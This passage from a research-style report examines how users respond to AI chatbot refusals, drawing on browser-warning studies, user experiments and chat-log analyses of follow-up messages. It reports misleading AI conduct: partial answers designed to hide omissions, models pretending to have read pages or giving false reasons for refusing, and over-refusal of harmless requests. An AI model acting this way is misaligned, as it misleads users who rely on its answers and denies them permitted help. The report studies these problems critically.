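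The increase from 56% to 75% doesn't show that the warnings became more persuasive, even though it looks almost as impressive as the effect of the redesign. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. If the browser warns her every time, her click-through rate is 90%. If it remembers her first decision, the rate is 50%, though she has visited the same sites. Remembering decisions for longer removes warnings that people would have ignored, so they heed a larger share of the rest. It still spares people pointless interruptions, which Weinberger and Felt hoped would make the remaining warnings more credible over time.

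Users can't override a chatbot's refusal, so the chatbot has no override to remember, but it can remember a decision the company has made about a user. If Anthropic accepts a security engineer into its Cyber Verification Program, the engineer shouldn't have to explain the same job in every conversation. As with Chrome's remembered overrides, the company must decide how long an approval should last. A long approval saves honest users trouble but gives an attacker who steals the account more time to use it.

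Systems can also remember things that count against the user, as OpenAI's do when they temporarily add extra checks to an account.

### What could take the place of the safe button

A browser warning can offer the user a way out without the browser maker having to provide anything else, since "back to safety" just closes the page. A chatbot has to offer something the user wants, or the user will be more inclined to type another prompt. In 2026, AI companies offer several alternatives, though they don't always include them in the refusal notice.

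| Way out | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A less capable model | Anthropic's apps switch to one automatically for some requests; OpenAI offers a retry on a faster model while it runs extra checks | The weaker model may not be able to do the job, or may also refuse |
| A safer version of the request | OpenAI's models can answer the safe part; its help page suggests asking for a defensive outcome | The user may need exactly the part that is missing |
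| Verified access | Anthropic's programme for people with a legitimate defensive purpose | The user has to apply |
| An appeal | A person or another system reviews the refusal | The user has to wait, and rewording is quicker |

Anthropic's automatic switch goes further than Chrome's blue button, because the user doesn't have to click anything. Most people will probably leave it on, just as most Firefox users kept the default setting for remembering their decision. If the classifier flags a simple question by mistake, the weaker model's answer may be good enough, so the user has no reason to reword the question. The engineer who needs the stronger model still has a reason to reword a flagged request.

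A suggested alternative is the closest match for the safe button in a security warning, because the company can put it in the notice and make it easy to choose. It also reveals little to an attacker, provided the model would have answered the suggested request anyway. But the suggestion has to fit the original request. Few people who ask about a particular flaw will probably accept a general lecture on cybersecurity instead.

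Verified access is the only one of these that can give legitimate users what they asked for without changing what the filter blocks for everyone else. It won't help an engineer who has to finish a test tonight, or people who never hear about it. Browser users rarely opened extra information, so a link in the notice should work better than a page in the help centre.

Shepherd and Renaud (2018), in *How to Design Browser Security and Privacy Alerts*, reviewed 72 papers and collected their advice, which includes offering people other ways to continue with their task and making it easy to contact someone about a warning. For AI refusals, an appeal would provide that contact. The company could also learn from appeals which refusals were wrong, even if the answer came too late for the person who complained. But some of the recommendations conflict. One source reports that users want the browser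 to block malicious sites for them, while others say the final decision should belong to the user.

Chrome's four-version experiment would be a good model for testing these options. A company could change the reason given for a refusal in one group, add a button with a suggested alternative in another, do both in a third, and keep its existing notice in a fourth for comparison. It would need to count how many people rewrote the original request as well as how many clicked the button, because someone who accepts an alternative can still go back and retry the original request.

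## How the wording of a refusal changes users' judgments

When Google's researchers gave Chrome's certificate warning clearer text but kept the old design, people heeded it only slightly more often. Wording could matter more for a chatbot, because a refusal is almost entirely words and arrives in the middle of a conversation. Researchers have found that wording changes how people judge a refusal, but they know much less about whether it affects what people do next.

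In an early controlled comparison, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) examined how people react when a chatbot denies a request because of a technical limit or a company policy. People found brief denials more frustrating than denials that gave information or steered them towards something else, and rated the brief ones less useful, appropriate and relevant. But the researchers didn't vary why the person was asking, and a student and a fraudster might react quite differently to the same refusal.

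### Five responses to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each use four chatbots, one each for dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and private information. With each chatbot, participants picked two topics from a list of five and sent a ready-made question on each. The researchers gave them an innocent motive for one question and a harmful motive for the other. For example, a participant who asked "How do vaccines work?" might play a medical student with an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful. Each person asked eight questions, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings in total.

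The researchers used GPT-4o to write five responses to each question in advance. A direct refusal only declined to answer, an explained refusal also gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave a vague, general answer without indicating that anything was missing, and full compliance answered the question.

Each participant got four full answers and one refusal of each kind (the researchers counted partial compliance as a refusal). For some participants, the chatbots answered the innocent questions and refused the harmful ones, while for the others they did the reverse. Participants rated each response on several scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how much each kind of refusal changed the ratings compared with a full answer.

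| | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
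| Feeling disturbed | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

On every measure, partial compliance worsened users' judgments less than half as much as a direct refusal did. People still preferred a full answer, even when playing someone with a harmful motive.

The nine AI models that Zheng and colleagues tested rarely used partial compliance, possibly because of how developers train them. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores responses during training, and the reward models in the study often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals.

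The researchers chose questions that all looked harmless, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", so that only the user's motive would make them harmful. A flat refusal to answer that question is absurd whatever the motive. The experiment is therefore a better guide to over-refusal than to refusals of requests for bomb instructions. A direct refusal might do less damage when the user can see why a chatbot would object.

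### Why motive seemed not to matter

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the kind of response largely shapes the user's experience and that the user's motive has a negligible effect. The kind of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while motive accounted for 0.04%. They recommended that developers concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent.

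The figure for motive is so small partly because opposite effects cancelled out. A harmful motive made full answers seem less appropriate and direct refusals more appropriate. The group averages, calculated by adding up coefficients from a regression in the paper's appendix, show both effects.

| Response | Effect of a harmful motive on appropriateness | Effect of a harmful motive on satisfaction |
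|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Partial compliance | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Redirection | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Explained refusal | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Direct refusal | +1.1 | +0.7 |

People playing a user with a harmful motive rated a direct refusal about one point more appropriate than people playing a user with an innocent motive did. Motive had almost no effect on the average rating across all the responses, half of which were full answers.

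Zheng and colleagues interpreted the same regression differently, as showing that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with innocent ones. But the regression included a variable for whether the chatbot had treated the user correctly, which is completely determined by the user's motive and the chatbot's response. A regression can't separate the effects of variables related in this way, so its individual coefficients mean little. The group averages don't have this problem, although the researchers didn't report whether the differences between them were statistically significant.

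Partial compliance came out ahead in both groups, beating a direct refusal by about 2.4 points of satisfaction among people with innocent motives and 1.7 among people with harmful ones. But these averages don't justify giving up on detecting intent, because people seem to mind a refusal less when they can see that they deserved it. This finding comes from people who were only pretending to have a harmful motive, and someone who really wanted to spread lies about vaccines might react worse.

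### What people vote for

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied people who had written their own requests. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two AI models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier to sort the responses in 49,938 comparisons. The classifier was right 88% of the time. Ethical refusals were those made for legal, moral or safety reasons, whether stated or implied. Technical refusals cited a lack of information or ability.

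| Response | Share of responses | Won the vote | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87% | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 1% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 3% | 8% | 4% |

After Pasch controlled for which models were competing and for features such as length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. An answer with a caution lowered it by only 7, so people seem to accept a caution if they also get an answer.

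Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment of the user, whereas a technical one describes a limit. This is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests. If someone asks for the current price of gold and one model says it has no live data, the other model may have made up a price, and a voter who notices will prefer the refusal. If someone asks for a rude joke and one model declines, the other may well have written the joke. To isolate the effect of the reason given, researchers would have to refuse the same request for both kinds of reason.

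Ethical refusals won a larger share of votes when the request was clearly a problem. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech or instructions for crime. These refusals won 11% of votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. They won 15% on prompts flagged for illegal activity, but only 5% on prompts flagged as violent or sexual. About 70% of the ethical refusals responded to prompts the tool hadn't flagged, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game.

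This fits the idea that people accept a refusal more easily when they can see the reason for it. However, these percentages don't account for what the other model did. Both models were probably more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. Ties were also more common on flagged prompts, at 45% compared with 38%.

Ethical refusals won more votes when they were longer or when their content was closer to the user's prompt. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the responses varied) went with a gain of 9 percentage points for length and 1.6 for similarity. Pasch recommends giving context or alternatives and avoiding stock phrases. But longer responses also won more often, by about 8 points, when Pasch analysed all the responses together, so voters may simply have liked length. Length made no significant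 difference to how often technical refusals won. Pasch also counted a response as a refusal if it declined the task and then suggested something else, so some of the long refusals may have won because they were useful.

The website's format probably exaggerates the penalty, because a voter who sees a refusal next to a good answer knows the refusal was avoidable. Someone using a single chatbot has no other answer to compare it with.

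### Tone and blame

A rude or bossy refusal might also provoke reactance. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with advice instead of refusals. They asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. One group got a direct chatbot ("You should not use a hosepipe"), another got a polite one that used phrases such as "you might consider", and a third got one that seemed to let its real opinion slip out before correcting itself.

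| | Direct | Polite | Slip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no change of intention | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers reporting that they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

One participant wrote that the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". The polite chatbot avoided most of this resentment, but some people found it bland and said they would forget its advice.

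The results may not carry over to refusals. A polite adviser can accurately say "you might consider" because the user still decides, but a chatbot that declines to write an exploit has already made the decision, and gentle phrasing doesn't change that. Some of the polite messages also gave a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables could be healthier, while the direct ones only gave orders, so explanations may account for part of the difference between the groups.

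Real refusals often have a moral tone. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that refusals tend to open with an apology and then make the matter sound more serious. In the terms of *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the study that sorted 16 models' responses to harmful prompts, such refusals threaten the user's "face", the public image people try to maintain. People who turn down a friend usually protect the friend's face by apologising, hedging or making excuses.

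Li and colleagues found that none of the models' refusals contained a hedge, and 90% declined outright instead of leaving the user to infer the refusal. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%, so the apologetic openings that Zappavigna described may be out of date. The models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%.

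Bluntness that suits one request can be wrong for another. In refusals about suicide and self-harm, where many users already feel ashamed, the models described the act or the intention as wrong about 40% of the time, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Sympathetic wording can also imply a judgment. When someone asked where to stab a person to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern implies the user is ill and might provoke them to contest the refusal. They studied only the models' responses, so they don't know whether users felt accused. Someone who asks how to paralyse a person may also need the referral, even if they resent it.

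### Refusals in conversations about mental health

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people experience refusals when they are upset. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had met a refusal while looking for support.

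Tang and colleagues describe a refusal as a process with five stages. The first is what the user expects of the chatbot. The chatbot then interprets something as risky, words its refusal, and refers the user to other help. The last is what happens to the user afterwards.

A well-worded refusal can still fail for other reasons. One user had come to see ChatGPT as a friend, partly through newspaper articles and other people's stories, so he reacted to a refusal as he might to a friend's betrayal and recalled thinking "how dare you?" Another user had been chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for. He would have preferred the chatbot to check what he meant before refusing, which a politer refusal wouldn't have done.

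The referral stage also caused problems. The same man felt "infantilized" by the suggestion that he see a doctor, since he already knew that doctors existed. A disabled woman avoided crisis lines because she feared a call could bring the police to her home. But the user who had been so angry with ChatGPT lived ten minutes from a hospital and later decided it had been right to send him for help.

His change of mind suggests that the timing of a rating matters. Participants in Tang and colleagues' survey rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for effects within the first few hours and 4.07 for effects over days or longer. Zheng and colleagues collected their ratings immediately. If people often come to accept a refusal later, immediate ratings will be too negative, at least for justified refusals. But Tang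 and colleagues' participants were mostly guessing how a refusal would affect somebody else, and the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where complaints are over-represented.

Professionals also rated refusals as more helpful than users did, with an average of 4.07 against 3.64. Several professionals thought a chatbot should hand over to a human in a crisis even if the user felt abandoned, because nobody could predict how that user would take anything else it wrote. One said that when she has to break a client's trust to keep them safe, she can try to repair the relationship later, and she doubted that an AI could.

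### What a reason adds, and whether it is true

Giving a reason makes a refusal seem much fairer but only a little more useful. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated explained refusals about 1.5 points higher than direct ones for transparency, 0.9 points higher for ethical appropriateness, and only 0.6 points higher for helpfulness. The explained refusals still didn't give people the information they wanted, such as how to make fire without matches.

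A reason for a refusal could be more useful in real life, where people can act on it. If our security engineer learns that the exploit was the problem, they can ask for a patch or apply for verified access. Zheng's participants couldn't reply to the chatbot, so they could only judge the reason as a piece of writing.

The reason given for a refusal also has to be true, and the user usually can't check it. A model writes that reason the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the context. If a separate classifier stopped the request, the model may have no information about what triggered the classifier.

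Chatbots have been unreliable about their own limits before. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no web access and couldn't run code. They found 450 conversations in which a user seemed to assume the chatbot had an ability it lacked, for example by giving it a web address to read. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these. In others it qualified its answer or pretended to have done what the user wanted. Among the most common misunderstandings, explicit refusals were rarest where pretending was easiest. These were older models and the limits were technical, but a model that can make up the contents of a web page can also make up a reason for refusing.

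O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers explain a tool's abilities to users somewhere outside the conversation. The same approach would work for refusals. If a classifier blocks a request, the company's app can display a notice based on the category the classifier recorded, instead of using the model's guess at the reason.

Companies also have an incentive to give the wrong reason. Voters on Chatbot Arena penalised "I can't" less than "I won't", and one user Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred it when the companion app Replika apologised for "still learning how to talk about this topic", because this felt kinder than being told that she had brought up something inappropriate. But that message is false if the company has permanently banned the topic, and the user may keep coming back to see whether the app has learned yet. There is little sign that models make such excuses for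 safety refusals, since only 1% of the refusals Li and colleagues analysed cited a lack of ability.

A chatbot can often refuse without blaming the user or lying. It could truthfully tell the security engineer that it cannot confirm who owns the server, which avoids an accusation and makes clear that the verification programme is the solution. "Helping with this would be unethical" is harsher, and it is wrong if the engineer does own the server.

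A more precise reason for a refusal can help attackers as well as honest users. Naming the general category, such as cybersecurity, reveals little, because an attacker who asks for malware already knows what the objection will be. Naming the exact detail that caused the refusal reveals much more, and honest users can usually manage without it if the notice includes what they can do next. None of these experiments tested how precise reasons affect attempts at evasion. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason may influence whether people revise their behaviour, lose trust or just rephrase, but they didn't test this either.

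### Partial answers that hide what they leave out

The partial compliance responses that did so well in Zheng's experiment, and that developers may therefore be tempted to copy, created what the researchers call an "illusion of compliance". They had instructed GPT-4o to appear cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and never to mention a limitation.

The illusion seems to have worked on many participants. They rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though only the explained refusal told them that the chatbot was declining. They did notice that partial answers gave them less, rating the chatbot's compliance 1.34 points lower than for full answers, compared with 4.18 points lower for direct refusals. They may have attributed the vagueness to a mediocre chatbot.

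A safe completion, the kind of partial answer that Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, can include a note that harmful details have been left out. Many models already combine an explicit refusal with help. In Li's study, 90% of refusals were explicit and 39% provided an alternative, so at least 29% did both.

The best argument for telling users that a filter has changed an answer is that they may otherwise rely on it. Suppose the security engineer asks how to test a server for a particular flaw and gets a vague list of steps with the crucial one missing. If the engineer thinks the list is complete, they may run the test, find nothing and report that the server is safe. After an honest refusal, they would have looked elsewhere. Users who don't know about the filter also can't appeal, ask for verified access or point out a mistake, so the company will hear about fewer of its errors.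 Anthropic has already had to apologise for hiding such a limit in Claude Fable 5.

Frequent users may also notice when a vague reply is a refusal. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed said that gentle changes of subject might suit newcomers, but that she had learned to recognise them as "camouflaged" refusals. They made it harder for her to work out what was happening and spoiled the voice she relied on for support. Outright refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she still preferred them because she could identify them.

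There are also arguments for not telling users that an answer is incomplete. An attacker who doesn't realise this may waste time on the answer, whereas with a notice, they know they have reached the filter's limit. A notice may also hurt someone who is already distressed. One professional told Tang and colleagues that a depressed person could conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Zheng and colleagues point out that people are also vague with one another to be polite. Someone who says "I'm not sure I'm free that weekend" may be sparing a friend's feelings.

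The argument about attackers is weaker than it looks, because a skilled attacker will probably notice that instructions don't work and can compare them with another model's answer. An honest beginner is less likely to notice and more likely to be harmed. The argument about distress is stronger, but it mostly supports kinder notices. A chatbot can say that it will keep listening but won't discuss one topic. The analogy with politeness doesn't help much, because a friend won't rely on a vague excuse the way a user might rely on a chatbot's answer to check whether a company's server is secure.

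Nobody knows how much of partial compliance's popularity depends on hiding what was left out. Redirection lowered satisfaction by 2.74 points, nearly twice as much as partial compliance. That could be because it openly declined, or because it then offered information on a different, safer topic instead of the one people had asked about. Zheng and colleagues could separate the two explanations by adding a sentence to the partial answers, such as "I've left out some of the details for safety reasons", and running the experiment again. If satisfaction hardly fell, companies would have no good reason to hide the omission from most users.

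### What a good rating can't predict

These studies measured ratings, votes or recollections, and none counted what people typed next. Zheng and colleagues came closest by asking how likely people were to use the chatbot again, but people were stating an intention with nothing at stake. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one prompt, partly because later messages could include attempts to get around the refusal.

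A refusal can be pleasant without being effective. Cox and colleagues mention an experiment by Johnson and colleagues on how people refuse a friend's request. Softer phrasing, using words like "could" and "should", seemed more polite but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. A friendly chatbot might even get more follow-up messages than a curt one, because the user feels there is room to negotiate.

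Satisfaction is also an odd goal when the user means harm. Participants liked full answers best whatever their motive, so a company that trained its models only to please people would produce models that never refused. A high rating for a partial answer may mean that the user got everything they needed or that they haven't yet noticed something is missing, and these two kinds of user are likely to send very different follow-up messages.

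## What users do after a refusal

Researchers need chat logs to find out what people type after a refusal, but AI companies keep most of theirs private. Two public collections provide some of this data. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from 2023, collected on a research website where people tried out and compared AI models. WildChat contains 4.8 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, collected on a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

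### How often chatbots refuse

Refusals are a minority of the replies in these logs, but estimates of their share vary a lot. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) grouped samples of 1,000 replies by meaning and looked for a group of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and less than 1% of the WildChat replies.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used an AI judge to label each reply and found many more refusals. In the LMSYS log, Vicuna-33b refused 6.3% of the time and Llama-2-13b-chat 21.8%. In ordinary WildChat traffic, the refusal rate was 1.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

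Differences between models can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Vicuna-13b produced about half of the LMSYS conversations, and by Kireyev's count it refused 9.5% of the time. Those refusals alone would put the log's average at about 5%, twice the figure Liu and colleagues found. The studies must have sampled different conversations or used different definitions of refusal.

Judges can easily disagree about whether a reply is a refusal, because many replies decline part of a request and help with the rest. Kireyev had two AI judges label GPT-4o-mini's first replies to risky prompts in WildChat. One labeled 978 replies as refusals, and the other labeled 339.

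Measured refusal rates also depend on which conversations researchers study. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied requests for stories in WildChat. Models refused about 23% of the explicit ones, which involved sex, fetishes or crude body humour, and 1.9% of the others. O'Brien and colleagues found phrases such as "I cannot" in 30.7% of their 450 programming conversations, in which users had assumed the chatbot could do something it couldn't.

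All these logs come from older models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a more recent figure, but it comes from a safety test rather than chat logs. Reflection's model Beam complied with 81.5% of the test's harmless requests. Ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals, because the test concentrates on subjects such as weapons, fraud and self-harm.

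Refusals cause few of the complaints in chat logs because they are fairly rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that drew negative feedback, about the same share as among replies chosen at random. They counted rephrasing as negative feedback, so most rephrasing in these logs probably followed a disappointing answer rather than a refusal. A company that treated every rephrased request as attempted evasion would mostly be counting people who wanted a better answer.

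### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing how many users write again after a refusal and after an answer can overstate the effect of the refusal if the comparison ignores what they asked. Users of Koala-13b, one of the models in the LMSYS log, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. When Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the difference fell to 3.1 points, small enough to be due to chance.

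Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer doesn't show the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations whatever the chatbot does. Suppose 100 people send a crude request out of curiosity, and 10% of them write again whether or not they get an answer. Another 100 people ask for help with a novel, and 50% of them write again either way. If the model refuses 80 of the crude requests and 10 of the novel requests, 13 of the 90 people who got a refusal will write again (14%), compared with 47 of the 110 who got an answer (43%). The gap is 28 percentage points, even though the refusals had no effect on whether people wrote again.

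The error can also go in the other direction. In a sample of risky WildChat prompts, GPT-4o-mini's users were about 2 percentage points more likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev's adjustment, they were 4.9 percentage points less likely to do so, though this difference could also be due to chance.

### Using inconsistent refusals as an experiment

An AI company could avoid this problem by refusing requests at random and watching what users do, but it would then have to answer some requests it considers too risky. Companies that build apps on someone else's model usually can't change what the model refuses.

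Kireyev's solution was to use the randomness that makes a model refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. If two people send the same prompt and only one gets a refusal, the refusal is randomly assigned, as in a small experiment.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides independent evidence that this happens often enough to be useful. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts 20 times each to four small downloadable models, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness in the model's replies. An AI judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one kind of reply, but some of that variation came from the judge, which could label similar replies differently.

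The inconsistency was greatest for borderline requests. About 89% of the requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies fell into the same category, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Consistent refusals limit what a natural experiment can show, because if a model refuses every request for bomb instructions, there are no answered requests to compare the refusals with.

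Kireyev applied the idea to 15 models. Some appear in more than one log, so there were 19 combinations of model and log. For each conversation, Kireyev recorded whether the model's first reply was a refusal and whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev also computed an embedding of the user's opening prompt and a risk score for it from OpenAI's moderation tool. An embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar prompts get similar lists. Kireyev analysed only prompts with a risk score above a low cutoff, because most refusals happen there.

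The result is an estimate of how much less likely people were to write again because they got a refusal. In symbols, it is

effect = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) over the conversations in which the model refused

where Y₁ is 1 if the user writes again after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y₀ is the same for an answer. Nobody can observe both for one conversation. Since the model refused, Y₀ has to come from similar conversations in which it answered.

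### Working through a matched pair

In one pair of conversations from the LMSYS log, Vicuna-13b received exactly the same prompt, a request for a slightly violent speech of the kind gangsters give to their younger brothers. The model refused in the first conversation and the user wrote nothing more, but in the second it answered and the user continued.

This pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. A pair scores 0 if both users leave or both carry on, and +1 if only the user who got the refusal carries on. One pair is very weak evidence, since the second user might just have had more time, but such differences should roughly cancel out over many pairs. If 150 of 1,000 pairs scored −1, 50 scored +1 and 800 scored 0, the average would be −0.1, which would mean that refusals lowered the share of users who carried on by 10 percentage points.

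Most prompts don't have a near-twin. Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky prompts, but Kireyev could form only 61 close pairs. The main estimate therefore uses every conversation. A statistical model, fitted to other conversations, predicts how likely each user would be to write again after an answer. The estimate is then

effect = (1/N) × [sum over refusals of (Y − m) − sum over answers of w × (Y − m)]

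where N is the number of refusals, Y is 1 if the user actually wrote again and 0 if not, and m is the predicted chance of writing again after an answer. The second sum corrects the predictions where they turn out to be wrong. The weight w is e/(1 − e), where e is the predicted chance of a refusal, so answers to the prompts most likely to be refused count most.

Kireyev describes a request for an episode, based on the film *Encanto*, where one character hypnotises another to act like a dog. The same prompt appeared in ten conversations with a GPT-4-Turbo model, which refused it nine times and answered it once. After one of the refusals, the predicted chance that the user would send another message was 29.3%. The user didn't, so that conversation contributes 0 − 0.293 = −0.293.

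In the conversation where the model answered, the prediction was 37.1%, but that user didn't write again either. The prediction was too high, which suggests it was also too high for similar refusals. With e at 0.497, w is 0.99 and the correction is +0.37. This pair alone is no evidence that the refusal drove anyone away. Across all 36,410 conversations with that model, including 5,943 refusals, the effect was −13.4 points.

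### How many users stop writing

Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, users were clearly less likely to write again after a refusal, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev took two kinds of sample from WildChat, one from general traffic and one chosen to include as many risky prompts as possible.

| Model | Log | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% range |
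|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
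| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Most users send only one message even when they get an answer, so these losses are a large share of the users who would have written again. Kireyev's figures imply that about 28% of users of the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo would have written again after an answer, but only 14% did after a refusal. In the seven combinations with a clear loss, refusals reduced the number of people who wrote again by about a quarter to a half.

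The six unclear results differ in precision. For GPT-4.1-mini, the range is so narrow that refusals can have had at most a small effect on whether people wrote again. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, the range includes both no effect and an 11-point drop.

Kireyev suggests that users react badly only to refusals from models with safety training, because the one model without any showed no effect. A single model is weak evidence for that conclusion. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with the second AI judge's labels, that model did show a small loss from refusals, of 2.4 points. The losses for the three GPT-4 models shrank to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points but remained clear. Vicuna-13b's loss shrank to 1.8 points and could have been due to chance.

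The two estimates for GPT-4o are a loss of 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample. Kireyev takes the difference as a sign that the effect depends on the users as well as the model. That seems likely, but the estimates' ranges overlap, so the difference might be due to chance. The apparent improvement across the three GPT-4 releases might also be due to chance, for the same reason.

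The estimates also assume that nothing besides the prompt affected both the refusal and the user's next step. This may not hold for the LMSYS log, because people could adjust how random the model's replies were and the site didn't record their choices. People who change that setting may also be more likely to keep testing. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. It would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn four of the seven clear losses, but a weaker one could overturn the other three.

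The length of a refusal may affect what users do next. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, short refusals were followed by a drop of 16.6 points and long ones by a drop of 9.6. This behavior fits the finding that Chatbot Arena voters preferred longer refusals. But the ranges overlap again, and the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of requests than long ones.

### What people write when they come back

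A user who writes again after a refusal might be arguing, apologising or asking about something else. Kireyev used an AI model to sort 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal and, for comparison, 2,000 sent after an answer. The table leaves out blank messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates, for example with manipulation or threats | 19.5% | 6.5% |
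| Changes the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, says goodbye or makes small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Kireyev describes these messages as mostly "renewed pressure on the refused request". This seems fair for the 20% that escalated. The 58% is harder to interpret because it includes both people who explained a legitimate purpose and people who invented one. When the AI had answered rather than refused, the same category includes anyone who refined their request, which is the usual reason for a second message.

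The difference in escalation may also be partly due to the requests, since Kireyev didn't match these two groups of messages the way the main analysis matched prompts. Models are more likely to refuse people who are already trying to manipulate them, and those people would probably have continued after an answer too. The refusal may have provoked some of the escalation, but these percentages don't show how much.

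The percentages also leave out users who didn't write again. The 13 combinations contained 22,242 refusals, so users wrote again in the same conversation after only 14% of them. They retried or rephrased after about 7% of all refusals and escalated after about 2%. An AI company that looked only at follow-up messages would greatly overestimate how combative its users are.

### The group that wrote more after a refusal

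GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the table whose users seemed noticeably more likely to write again after a refusal, by 8.2 points. The range is −5.9 to +22.2, so the increase could be chance, but the messages suggest a possible explanation.

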